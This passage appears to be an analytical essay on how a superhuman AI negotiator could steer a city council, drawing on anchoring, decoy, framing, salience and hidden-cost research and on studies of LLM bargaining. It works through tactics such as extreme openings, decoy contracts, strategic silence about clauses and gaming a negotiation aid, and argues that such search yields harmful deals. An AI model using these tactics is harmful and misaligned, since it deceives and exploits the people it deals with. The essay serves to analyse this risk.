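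The recipients, however, gained slightly less than those who received a single offer, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's summary of the experiments. If the total value of the deal rose while the recipients gained less, the proposers took all of the increase and a little more, and the recipients still thought better of them. A council's satisfaction with the process is therefore poor evidence that it got a good deal.

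The city can still do better with several offers than with one. Suppose three packages are each worth 80 to the operator but 10, 20 and 35 to the city, and the AI doesn't know which is worth most to the city. If it sends one at random, the city gets about 22 on average. If it sends all three, the city can pick the one worth 35, and the operator still gets 80. The reply can also lead to a better deal. If the job candidate says that the second package is best but the salary is too low, the manager learns that salary matters more to the candidate than remote work, and they can trade remote work for a higher salary.

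The recipients in the experiments probably did worse because they countered less firmly. If so, a recipient could still benefit from the menu by using it to learn which trades are possible and then countering as firmly as before. But, as in the theory of veto bargaining, an AI that already knew what the city wanted would not need to send a menu.

The recipient also has to take the proposer's word that the packages are equivalent. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* gives the example of a software company that charged $1 million for payment within 30 days or $1.5 million for payment within 120 days. A customer who chose the later date would pay an extra $500,000 to delay a $1 million payment by 90 days. The company is unlikely to have valued the two equally. Its profits rose after it began making such offers.

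### Too many issues to trade

The menus so far have had three or four options and only a few terms. *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested, on a small scale, the earlier forecast that an AI could handle far more issues at once than people can. In the study, 32 people negotiated a lease as the tenant, with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as a landlord instructed to maximise its own score. Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven issues, such as the rent, the deposit and the rules on pets. Every issue had seven options, and each side could see only its own points. There are 343 possible leases with three issues, 16,807 with five and 823,543 with seven.

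The tenants' payoffs, measured as a percentage of the most they could have scored, held steady as the number of issues rose from one to three, then fell sharply at five and again at seven. The tenants also returned to their earlier proposals more often and took longer to start each reply. Their confidence fell too, so they seem to have known they were struggling. The combined payoff of tenant and landlord did not change significantly with the number of issues. This suggests that much of what the tenants lost went to the landlord, though the evidence is tentative because the study had only 32 people.

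Negotiations between people show a similar pattern. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 38,063 negotiations and found that adding issues made no difference to joint gains up to three issues and reduced them beyond that. In principle more issues should help, since they give the parties more to trade. The paper also found that the number of issues had no effect on how often talks ended without a deal, which suggests that the right to refuse does little to protect negotiators from overload.

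Part of the reason may be how people divide up the issues. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) reports experiments with 815 participants in which negotiators who faced more issues sorted them into a larger number of small groups. This separated issues they could have traded against each other, which made their agreements worse. A council that discusses household bills in March and contract length in May may never notice that it could give way on one to gain on the other.

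The limit of three issues is tentative. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai tested no even numbers, so the decline could begin at four issues or at five, and they gave all the issues equal weight. Their participants also worked alone for up to 15 minutes per negotiation, whereas a city has lawyers and spreadsheets. But a power contract has many more than seven issues, and the AI can add more at any time.

The participants later negotiated again with a visual aid that included a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each option. The grid shaded an option green if it was good enough for the tenant and the landlord seemed likely to accept it. A bar underneath showed how close the two sides were to agreement and whom the likely terms favoured. With the aid, the tenants' payoffs no longer fell significantly as the number of issues grew. With seven issues, their agreements were 12.4 points closer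 to the set of deals in which neither side could do better without making the other worse off. With one issue, the aid made almost no difference.

Everyone completed the unaided round first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is also unclear whether the aid saved time, since Parmar and Silpasuwanchai report in one place that it shortened the conversations and in another that it lengthened them. Still, the result is encouraging, because the aid only kept track of what had happened and didn't recommend any offers.

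The grid would be easier to fool than a human adviser, though. It estimates what the landlord will accept from what the landlord has proposed. After each proposal, it gives a weight of up to 0.8 to the proposed option, 0.4 to the options on either side and 0.1 to the rest, and it gives less weight to anything outside the range of earlier proposals. GPT-4's instructions did not mention the grid. A more capable AI that knew about it could keep all its proposals within a narrow band, and the grid would highlight whatever the tenant could tolerate in that band and leave better deals unshaded.

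## How do first offers pull the final terms?

The visual aid in the lease experiment used a landlord's early proposals as a guide to what was possible. People use anchors in much the same way, even when the number is plainly meaningless. Orr and Guthrie describe the classic demonstration in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%.

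An opening demand can sway professionals too. In another study that Orr and Guthrie describe, trial judges read about a truck accident and said what damages they would award. Some learned that the plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, which the rules of evidence required them to ignore. Those judges awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 among judges who had heard only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money. The medians were much closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so a few very large awards probably account for much of the gap between the averages.

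Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and it stays large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when people merely see a number and don't compare anything with it. It is also less reliable for prices than for facts. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, and noted that early studies found strong effects while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects.

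### Why the number sticks

Suppose the AI wants the city to pay its operator a yearly fee for running the grid, and the city's staff would find any fee between $40 million and $60 million plausible. According to one account of anchoring, called insufficient adjustment, people start from the number they have heard and adjust it only until they reach a plausible value. Staff would therefore stop near $60 million if the AI opened at $90 million, but near $40 million if it opened at $20 million.

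The other main explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To judge whether $90 million could be right, the staff look for reasons it might be. They think of storm damage and ageing transformers, and still have these facts in mind when they work out their own figure. The psychologist Adam Galinsky gives similar examples in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. A high list price led estate agents to notice a house's spacious rooms and new roof, while a low anchor led mechanics to notice a car's worn belts. If this account is right, an anchor works partly by changing how much weight people give to each consequence of a deal, so it overlaps with salience.

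A simpler theory is that any number in mind pulls the next one towards it. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler tested this by asking people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The figure affected estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width, so the meaning of the number matters as well as its size.

The two main accounts imply different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon because adjusting is tiring, paying them to be accurate should help, but Orr and Guthrie report that such payments have mostly made little difference. If the cause is selective recall, looking for facts that point the other way should help. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues compared eight proposed mechanisms in two experiments with 2,121 people and found that selective recall best explained why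 ambitious first offers drew more favourable counter-offers.

It can also be reasonable to be swayed by an offer, because the other side may know something you don't. Orr and Guthrie doubt that this explains much in negotiation, where people have reason to distrust an opponent's figures. It could matter more with a superhuman AI. The council would be right to think that the AI knows what running a grid costs, but couldn't easily tell how much of the $90 million reflects that knowledge.

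### First offers between people

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports the best-known negotiation experiments. In its three experiments with a buyer and a seller, whoever made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. Galinsky and Mussweiler had some of the people who received the first offer focus on reasons to doubt it: the other side's alternatives to a deal in the first experiment, the other side's reservation price in the second, and their own target in the third. Each of these removed the first mover's advantage.

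Selective recall would predict this, because someone who is thinking about how few other buyers the seller has is not thinking about the new roof. The exercise also takes little effort, although a council can only do it well if it knows something about the operator's alternatives, such as whether other cities are bidding for the same crews.

Later research supports the basic result. Petrowsky and colleagues pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found that first movers did better than second movers by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen first mover would beat a randomly chosen second mover about 62% of the time. But the true effect differs so much between settings that going first would probably hurt in a little under a quarter of them.

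How much a negotiator asks for matters more than whether they go first. In experiments that compared ambitious first offers with moderate ones, the ambitious offers improved the proposer's terms by 1.14 standard deviations, which corresponds to an ambitious opener getting better terms than a moderate one about 79% of the time. Across studies where negotiators chose their own openings, the size of the first offer accounted for 38% of the variation in final terms. Some of that association must reflect circumstances, since people in a strong position can open higher, but this doesn't affect the experiments that assigned the opening.

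Knowledge and experience seem to give only limited protection against anchors. Orr and Guthrie expected anchors to have less effect on experienced negotiators and on people who knew more about the item's value. In a meta-analysis of only 19 effects, they found "some-but only some-support" for each idea.

An extreme opening can also make a later concession look generous. In an experiment by Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie, students considered a final settlement offer of $12,000 for a defective car. They were more likely to accept it if the seller had opened at $2,000 rather than $10,000. The students who had first heard $10,000 expected more. A proposer can therefore gain from an opening offer that nobody would accept, provided the proposer then improves it.

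The way an offer is stated also affects how strongly it anchors. Experiments suggest that an asking price of $4,985 anchors a buyer more strongly than one of $5,000, because buyers assume that a seller who names an exact figure knows what the item is worth. A seller can lose this advantage by being too precise with an expert. If the seller instead asks for a range, such as "$5,000 to $5,500", the buyer may feel that an offer far below $5,000 would be rude. An AI could easily produce exact figures and support them with pages of real calculations, so even an expert might struggle to dismiss them as bluster.

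### When moving first backfires

Ambitious first offers make negotiations more likely to end without a deal, and the figures for final terms leave out those negotiations. Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious first offers raised the rate of failure by 0.42 standard deviations, though this estimate is based on only 13 effects. Such offers also left recipients less satisfied. In the two experiments, anger explained both results.

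A first mover can also ask for too little. According to Columbia Business School, Galinsky advises first movers to know what the item is worth to the market, to the other side and to themselves. A seller who relies only on a used car's book value, for instance, may name a price below what an eager buyer was about to offer, and can hardly raise it afterwards.

An opening offer can also reveal the proposer's priorities. If the AI's first draft puts the power lines underground, a city that already wanted that can pretend not to care and demand a lower fee for agreeing. This risk grows with the number of issues. Petrowsky and colleagues found that both the benefits and the costs of first offers shrink as negotiations become more complex, so a price anchor may have less effect on a contract with dozens of clauses than on the sale of a car.

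The last risk is to the proposer's reputation. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) argues that people who resent an aggressive opening may judge the proposer's later intentions harshly and bargain harder next time, turning a short-term gain into a long-term loss. An operator that deals with hundreds of cities has more reason to worry about this than someone selling one car.

Most of these risks come from not knowing enough about the other side. The AI described earlier could predict roughly what the council would pay and what would offend it, so it would be less likely to ask for too little or provoke a walkout. Human first movers are cautious because they might make these mistakes, and a better-informed proposer would have less need for caution.

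### What language models do with anchors

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament from Yale and Tsinghua in which five language models bargained over second-hand and retail goods. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew its own reservation price but not the other's. The seller always named a price first, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. For 400 of the 600 items, a deal could benefit both sides.

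OpenAI's o3 was the best seller, taking 77.0% of the surplus in the deals it made and closing 95.6% of the feasible ones. On average it opened at 3.04 times its cost, meaning the lowest price it could accept, while the other four sellers opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of the gap between its current price and its cost with each new offer. Bergemann and colleagues call this "anchor high, concede to close".

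Suppose the grid operator would accept any fee above $40 million and the city would pay up to $60 million. An operator that bargained like o3 would open at about $122 million. After two typical concessions it would be asking for $56.5 million, which is within the city's limit and looks like a bargain next to the opening offer. The same contrast made $12,000 attractive to Korobkin and Guthrie's students. The final fee would be $55.4 million if the operator got 77% of the surplus, and $49.9 million if it got 49.6%, the share taken by DeepSeek-V3, the weakest seller.

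However, the tournament doesn't show that the high opening caused the high share. The models chose their own openings, and o3 differs from the other models in many ways besides its first price. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro took 72.6% with an ordinary opening by conceding slowly, though it closed fewer deals as a seller than any other model. If it opened at $80 million for the grid and gave up its usual 43% of the gap each time, it would be asking for $53 million after two concessions. It would start about $42 million below o3 and end only $3.5 million below it, so the concessions after the opening matter a great deal.

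The openings may also be less extreme than they sound. For the items from Craigslist, an American classified advertising site, the seller's cost was between 30% and 45% of the price in the real listing. An opening at three times cost would therefore be 90% to 135% of that price. All five models were also instructed to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the tournament shows how well they carried out this strategy but not whether they would have chosen it.

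Making the first offer seems to help a seller much more when the model negotiates well afterward. When DeepSeek-V3 played both sides, the seller went first but took only 51.5% of the surplus. When o3 played both sides, the seller took 67.7%, and o3 took 88.4% when selling to Gemini-2.5-Flash, the softest buyer.

Sellers had explicit orders never to sell at a loss. But when o3 was the buyer, they did so in 5% of the 200 cases where no deal could benefit both sides, and GPT-4.1 as seller did so in 11.5%. With any other buyer, the rate was at most 0.4%. Bergemann and colleagues think o3's aggressive offers wore down the weaker models.

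Tough bargaining also had mixed results when Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models. Training the models to copy examples of firm negotiation roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most tests. But when the larger model played the seller against GPT-4.1, the proportion of feasible deals it closed fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Further training through trial and error restored the closing rate but erased the gain in surplus share. Learning when to concede seems to be harder than learning to open high.

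*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller study that did assign the opening offers. Three older Gemini models bought a camera from a seller that opened at $520 or $550. The extra $30 raised the average final price by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40, depending on the buyer. Letting the buyer open instead lowered the price further for two of the models but raised it for the third, gemini-1.5-flash, which may have asked for too little. This study is better evidence of cause and effect than the tournament, although it covers only one product.

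### Knowing what the other side wants

A superhuman negotiator would presumably choose its opening offer to suit the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether current models do this. In their experiments at Salesforce, two copies of a model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the warranty and the delivery date. In some runs, one or both copies received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with instructions on how to exploit it by giving the other side just enough to accept and keeping the rest.

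The models understood the list but used it poorly. When only the seller had it, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the buyer's ideal deal, while the seller's own result fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's private reasoning often named the buyer's priorities correctly, but the seller then tended to satisfy them without asking for much in return. Deals were no more efficient when both models had to write down something to give and something to demand in return before each offer. Cosentino and colleagues ran most of the tests on the model Qwen3-235B and found the same weakness in sellers when they repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1.

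In 123 deals for the same type of car, the final price followed the first price either side mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models adjust from the first number mentioned because they have no better plan. The pattern fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a conversation that starts with a luxury interior might lead to both a high opening price and a high final one. Price also made up only 17% of what the buyer cared about, so even if the opening fixed the price, most of the deal's value to the buyer would depend on other terms.

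*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rigidity in four small OpenAI models. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in the same situation made offers centred near $230,000 and settled there. The models' offers clustered near one end of the range or the other and changed little when one side was desperate to sell or buy. But the published instructions give the buyer a target price of $225,000, so the buyers may simply have been following instructions.

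These results are reassuring about the models tested, most of which date from 2025 or earlier. In the theory of veto bargaining, a proposer that knows the council's preferences has little reason to be generous. The Salesforce sellers had much of the same kind of knowledge but became more generous, because they couldn't turn it into a plan that lasted several turns. A model that could make such a plan could open as o3 did and also judge accurately where to stop.

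### Anchoring the form of a deal

The anchors in all of these studies were numbers. An opening draft also sets the form of a deal, such as who owns the grid, how long the contract lasts and which matters it covers. The council might cut the fee by a third but never consider an alternative to a thirty-year contract with a private operator. An anchor on form would act more like a menu than a price anchor does, because it would change which deals people look for rather than what a deal seems to be worth.

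It is plausible that people anchor on an offer's form, such as which issues it includes. Negotiation researchers have suggested that an early offer could fix attention on those issues and keep the parties from adding others that would leave both better off. But none of the experiments described here tested this. Even in the ten-term car deal, Cosentino and colleagues chose the terms in advance and neither side could add to them. The finding that first offers matter less in complex negotiations doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns only how far a first offer moves the terms already on the table.

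If form does anchor people, a price anchor could help to hide that effect. Suppose the AI opens with a harsher version of contract C that would leave the city 5 worse off than it is now and give the operator 105. After weeks of hard bargaining the AI gives up 20, and the city signs the original contract C, worth 15 to the city and 85 to the operator. The council can truthfully tell its voters that it won a large concession, but the city gets 45 less than it would have under contract D.

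## How can a proposer control which consequences get noticed?

Psychologists call what people compare an outcome with a "reference point". The harsh opening draft in the last example was one. A proposer can also set a reference point without making an offer, by describing the same options in different words. The two descriptions can both be true.

### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that experts expected a disease to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain.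 Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that each further life, saved or lost, makes less impression than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reproduces a formula they published later, which raises the amount at stake to the power of 0.88. Saving 200 people then counts as 106, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 counts as only 93, so certainty looks better. For deaths, 400 counts as 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 as 186, so the gamble looks less bad. (Losses also count about twice as much as gains, but that makes no difference here because it applies to both options.)

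Later experiments found a smaller but reliable effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the study with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. *To save or lose?* (2022) reports the same pattern in all 49 countries it covered, with 102,830 respondents. Kühberger describes another project that varied the numbers, the wording and the subject, from human lives to crops, and found an average shift of about 26 percentage points.

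Suppose one grid contract saves the city $20 million for certain, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving $60 million and otherwise saves nothing. If the AI wants the city to choose the riskier contract, it can measure both against a $60 million savings target, which it may have introduced in its opening presentation. Measured that way, the first contract is certain to fall $40 million short.

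Framing has limits, though. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared when the certain option was stated both ways, as 200 people saved and 400 dead. A council could restate any option this way in a few minutes. Framing also has much less effect when the aim is to get people to act. Stressing the losses from not acting, rather than the gains from acting, changes a message's persuasiveness by only about 0.10 standard deviations.

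In the disease experiment, the two descriptions contain the same information. A proposer can usually also choose which consequences to mention, because a contract has more of them than any summary can include.

### What stands out

The examples so far have assumed how much weight the council gives to lock-in. *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) offers a theory of where such weights come from. In its model, a feature of an option is salient if it is far from the average level of that feature among the options on offer, and people give salient features too much weight. Salience depends on the proportional difference, so a gap of 5 stands out more when the average is 10 than when it is 100. One simple measure of salience with this property is the gap divided by the sum of the feature's level and the average.

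Contracts B and C have an average lock-in cost of 20, so C's cost of 30 has a salience of 10/50, or 0.20. Their average saving is 37.5, so C's saving of 45 has a salience of 7.5/82.5, or 0.09. C's lock-in cost therefore stands out more than its saving. If the council gives full weight to the more salient feature of each contract and a weight of 0.8 to the other, C seems to be worth 0.8 × 45 − 30 = 6. By the same method, B seems to be worth 14, so the council picks B.

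Now the AI adds contract F from the earlier example, where it made C the middle option. F has savings of 50 and a lock-in cost of 45.

| Contract | Savings | Lock-in cost | True value | More salient feature without F | Perceived value | More salient feature with F | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | Lock-in | 14 | Lock-in | 14 |
| C | 45 | 30 | 15 | Lock-in | 6 | Savings | 21 |
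| F | 50 | 45 | 5 | – | – | Lock-in | −5 |

F raises the average lock-in cost to 28.3, which makes C's 30 look ordinary. C's savings now stand out slightly more than its lock-in (0.038 versus 0.029), so the council switches from B to C even though neither contract has changed.

That margin is thin. Contract E, the decoy with savings of 45 and a lock-in cost of 40, would have made C's two features equally salient, and under this rule the council would have stayed with B. A human adviser could hardly guess that E fails and F works. A program could be used to test thousands of decoys and identify the ones that work, but only if the rule describes the council accurately, and real people are unlikely to switch so abruptly at a threshold. Bordalo and colleagues show that their model can account for decoy effects and several other puzzles, but researchers had already documented these, so the support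 is weaker than a successful prediction would be.

An AI that writes the whole menu could also give every contract the same lock-in cost. In the model, lock-in would then have a salience of zero, because no contract would differ from the average. Even a council that gave lock-in a weight of 0.8 could sign the losing contract from earlier, with savings of 25 and a lock-in cost of 30, because it would value the contract at 25 − 0.8 × 30 = 1. The lock-in would stand out only if the council compared the contracts with something the AI had not written, such as the council's present arrangement.

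### Why competitors may not point out the cost

Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a rival operator may not tell the city about the lock-in. A shrouded attribute is a cost that sellers keep out of view, such as the price of ink for a cheap printer.

Suppose any operator's cost of serving a city is 100, and operators charge another 20 over the years for changes to the contract. Half of all cities overlook these charges, while the other half expect them and avoid them by spending 5 on planning. Competition drives the advertised price down to 90. Operators then collect 110 from each city that overlooked the charges and 90 from each city that avoided them, so they break even on average.

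An honest operator now offers a price of 100 with no later charges. The unwary cities compare it with 90 and ignore the honest offer, so the operator runs a campaign to explain its rivals' charges. But a city that learns about them can take a rival's contract, spend 5 on planning to avoid those charges, and pay 95 in total. The campaign therefore gains the honest operator no customers.

Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing" and find that it persists even if advertising is free. The curse also means that an operator's low profits don't prove that its contracts are good. According to *Shrouded Attributes* (2024), a Duke University lecture, competition can push profits to zero while inefficient contracts survive.

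The curse arises only when the hidden cost is cheap to avoid. If planning cost the careful cities 15 instead of 5, they would pay 105 with the rival and would switch to the honest operator. Lock-in is probably closer to this case, since a city can't easily avoid it after signing. So if there is a rival and it has noticed the lock-in, it would have good reason to point it out.

### A fee at the checkout

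*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed a large field experiment on what happens when a seller delays showing buyers a fee. It took place on StubHub, an American website where people resell tickets to events, which charged buyers a fee of about 15%. For about ten days in August 2015, half of StubHub's American visitors saw prices that included the fee from the start, and the other half saw the fee only at the checkout. Several million people took part. Everyone saw the full price before paying and could back out with a click.

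Blake and colleagues found that people who saw the fee late were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more, which implies that their average purchase was about 6% larger. Someone willing to spend $100 would pick a ticket listed at $100, find at the checkout that it cost $115, and often buy it anyway instead of going back for one listed at $87. More expensive tickets accounted for at least 28% of the extra revenue. The share is probably higher, because the late fee also led some people to buy who otherwise wouldn't have, and they tend to choose cheaper seats.

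Visitors who saw the fee late were more likely to leave at the checkout, and more of them went back to look at other tickets, often several times. Experienced users were less affected than new ones, but they still spent more when they saw the fee late. StubHub later switched the whole site to showing fees late, which led sellers to list better seats.

Revealing fees late doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at the checkout. More people started to buy a ticket, but more gave up when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. The result may differ from StubHub's because cinema-goers have usually picked a film already, whereas StubHub users are comparing hundreds of seats.

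A council has lawyers and much more time than a ticket buyer, but backing out is harder for it. If it announced the savings in March and its staff brought it the lock-in schedule in September, members would have to explain why they had changed their minds if they backed out.

### Why silence should give a seller away

One economic theory predicts the opposite. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller who can prove the truth and cannot lie will reveal everything, because a sceptical buyer will treat silence as bad news.

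Suppose the lock-in cost of a contract is 0, 10, 20 or 30, each equally likely, and only the operator knows which. If the operator says nothing, the city's first guess is the average, 15. An operator whose cost is 0 or 10 will therefore prove it. Silence then means the cost is 20 or 30, with an average of 25, so an operator whose cost is 20 will prove it as well. Only an operator whose cost is 30 has no reason to prove it, so the city can infer from silence that the cost is 30.

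The same suspicion works against selective evidence. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. A sceptical customer would ask why the salesman chose that chart and what a different one would have shown. Gabaix and Laibson agree that firms would stop hiding prices if all customers assumed that hidden prices were high. In their model, firms still hide prices only because some customers never think about add-ons such as printer ink.

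So the theory protects a city that knows which figures to ask for. It helps less in the original grid example, where the contract includes the lock-in clause and so there is no omission to make the city suspicious. It fails altogether if the city doesn't know there is a question to ask.

### Questions that nobody thinks of

In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) analyses a buyer and a seller who start from a standard contract. The standard design may suit the buyer, or the buyer may need a different one that neither has thought of yet. Both can spend effort looking for problems before they sign. Tirole calls any mention of the better design an "eye-opener", because describing it is enough to show the buyer that they need it. A seller who has found it therefore can't charge for the idea.

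Suppose the standard grid contract lacks a clause that would let the city generate its own power, which makes the contract worth $40 million less to the city. Adding the clause now would cost nothing. Adding it later would cost $8 million, leaving a gain of $32 million that the two sides would split equally. The council hasn't thought of the clause, but it suspects there is a 25% chance that the contract has some flaw of this size, so it bargains $5 million off the price.

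If the AI knows about the clause and keeps quiet, its operator gives up $5 million now and collects $16 million later, for a net gain of $11 million. The city ends up $19 million worse off than if the AI had spoken, because it bears that $11 million and changing the contract costs it another $8 million. With these numbers, the operator would gain from speaking up only if the council were already more than 80% sure that something was wrong.

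The council's suspicion doesn't force the operator to reveal the truth. An operator with a low lock-in cost can prove the figure, but even an operator with a flawless contract can't prove that it contains no problem the city has overlooked. Operators therefore stay silent whether or not their contracts are flawed, and the council can only ask for a discount that reflects the average risk.

Knowledge gives the AI less of an advantage in this model than one might expect, because an operator that had never thought of the clause would also give up 5 and collect 16. The AI would gain more if it could write the standard contract itself and choose which clauses to leave out, but Tirole takes the standard contract as given. When the seller does better by keeping quiet, the buyer spends more on searching for flaws than the search is worth to both sides combined, since much of the effort only decides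 who gets the money.

Tirole's parties know that they may be missing something. A council that didn't suspect this would ask for no discount, and the operator would collect the full $16 million. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) studies an employer whose worker doesn't know all the available actions. It shows that the employer sometimes does best with an incomplete contract that keeps the worker unaware, and sometimes with a complete one. Mentioning an action lets the worker take it, which may benefit the employer, but it can also give the worker new ways to act against the employer's interests. An AI would face the same decision about each consequence of a deal, and would mention those that helped its case.

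### Late, scattered and new costs

The StubHub fee was small and familiar, and buyers saw it within minutes. The experiment therefore probably understates how well a proposer could keep people from noticing a cost that is large, unfamiliar and slow to appear.

A delayed cost is not visible when a council votes on a contract. By the time the lock-in starts to hurt, the members who voted for it will have left office, and other cities may have signed the same terms without any bad experience to learn from. It is also hard to tell whether a council is neglecting the future or discounting it sensibly. At an ordinary discount rate of 3% a year, a cost of $1 million in thirty years counts as about $412,000 today, so a council that gives such a cost less than half its face value may be reasonable. Tirole adds that a buyer has no incentive to keep looking for flaws after signing, because the seller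 can then demand a share of the gain from fixing them.

People also miss costs that are spread over several decisions. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices at once. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000; the second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which has the same odds but a larger gain ($250) and a smaller loss ($750). When another 86 students saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

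The first group had both choices in front of them and were told to look at both before answering. A city's costs are rarely seen side by side like this. A grid contract might slightly raise the cost of charging buses, heating schools and running water pumps, and each department would see an increase too small to complain about.

Experience can't help people notice a harm that has no precedent. The fee affected regular StubHub users less, probably because they had seen it before, but nobody has experience with thirty-year contracts with a superhuman AI. The city can't find the harm in other cities' contracts, and the AI's silence about it gives nobody a reason to be suspicious. Under contract C, for example, the city might stop hiring grid engineers because the operator does their work. The savings on salaries would appear in the first year's budget, but the harm would appear only thirty years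 later, when the contract ran out and nobody at city hall could judge the next one.

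## When can a deal that both sides welcome harm one of them?

A city that overlooks a cost can sign a contract that leaves it worse off than having no deal, as in the example with savings of 25 and a lock-in cost of 30. The example doesn't show that such contracts are common. If they were rare, a council could tolerate the occasional mistake, but the worry is that a superhuman negotiator would search for them.

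### The selection argument

The argument has five premises:

1. The AI can compare far more deals than the human side can.
2. It knows the consequences of each deal better than the human side does, and can predict which ones the human side will overlook.
3. Its interests partly conflict with the human side's.
4. The human side accepts a deal if it seems better than walking away.
5. The AI proposes whichever acceptable-looking deal suits it best.

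The AI will therefore tend to propose deals that look better to the human side than they are. If it searches widely enough, the deal it ranks highest may well be worse for the humans than walking away.

A council's right to refuse protects it from harmful deals only if it judges those deals correctly. If it makes mistakes, its veto protects perceived value, *V′*, but not true value, *V*, when the two differ.

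This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to harm the city. If it ranks contracts by how much they earn its operator and removes those the council would reject, contracts with large costs that the council overlooks stay on the list. Many of them rank high because the operator often gains what the city loses.

### How bad could the worst deal be?

As a rough toy model, suppose the true values of all possible deals follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and walking away is worth 0. The human side perceives each deal's value as its true value plus an error, which follows the same bell curve and is independent of the true value. If one unit is $20 million, about two thirds of possible contracts are worth between −$20 million and $20 million to the city.

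First, suppose the AI proposes the deal that looks best to the city. Because values and errors vary equally, half of that deal's apparent value is error on average. The best-looking of a thousand deals seems to be worth about 4.6 but is worth about 2.3. For a million deals, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. The city gets less than it expected, but far more than it would get by walking away.

Now suppose the AI wants the city to lose as much as possible. A deal that costs the city *u* looks acceptable only if the error in its favour is larger than *u*. The chance of this is *Q(u)*, the area of the bell curve above *u*. Adding up all losses greater than *t*, and writing *φ* for the height of the bell curve, the chance that a random deal costs the city more than *t* and still looks acceptable is

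∫ *φ(u)* *Q(u)* d*u*, from *t* to infinity, = *Q(t)*² / 2.

(The integral is easy because the slope of *Q*² is −2*φQ*.) When *t* is 0, one deal in eight looks acceptable but harms the city. Half of all deals look acceptable, so one in four of those is harmful. Deals that look acceptable but harm the city by more than 2 make up only about one in 3,900 of all deals, and those that harm it by more than 3 make up only one in 1.1 million.

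A human negotiator who drafts a few dozen contracts will probably never see one of these deals. An AI that searches *n* deals should expect to find about one that is at least as bad as *t*, where *n* × *Q(t)*² / 2 = 1.

| Deals searched | Worst deal that still looks acceptable | Worst deal of all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | −3.0 | −4.8 |
| 1,000,000,000 | −3.9 | −6.0 |

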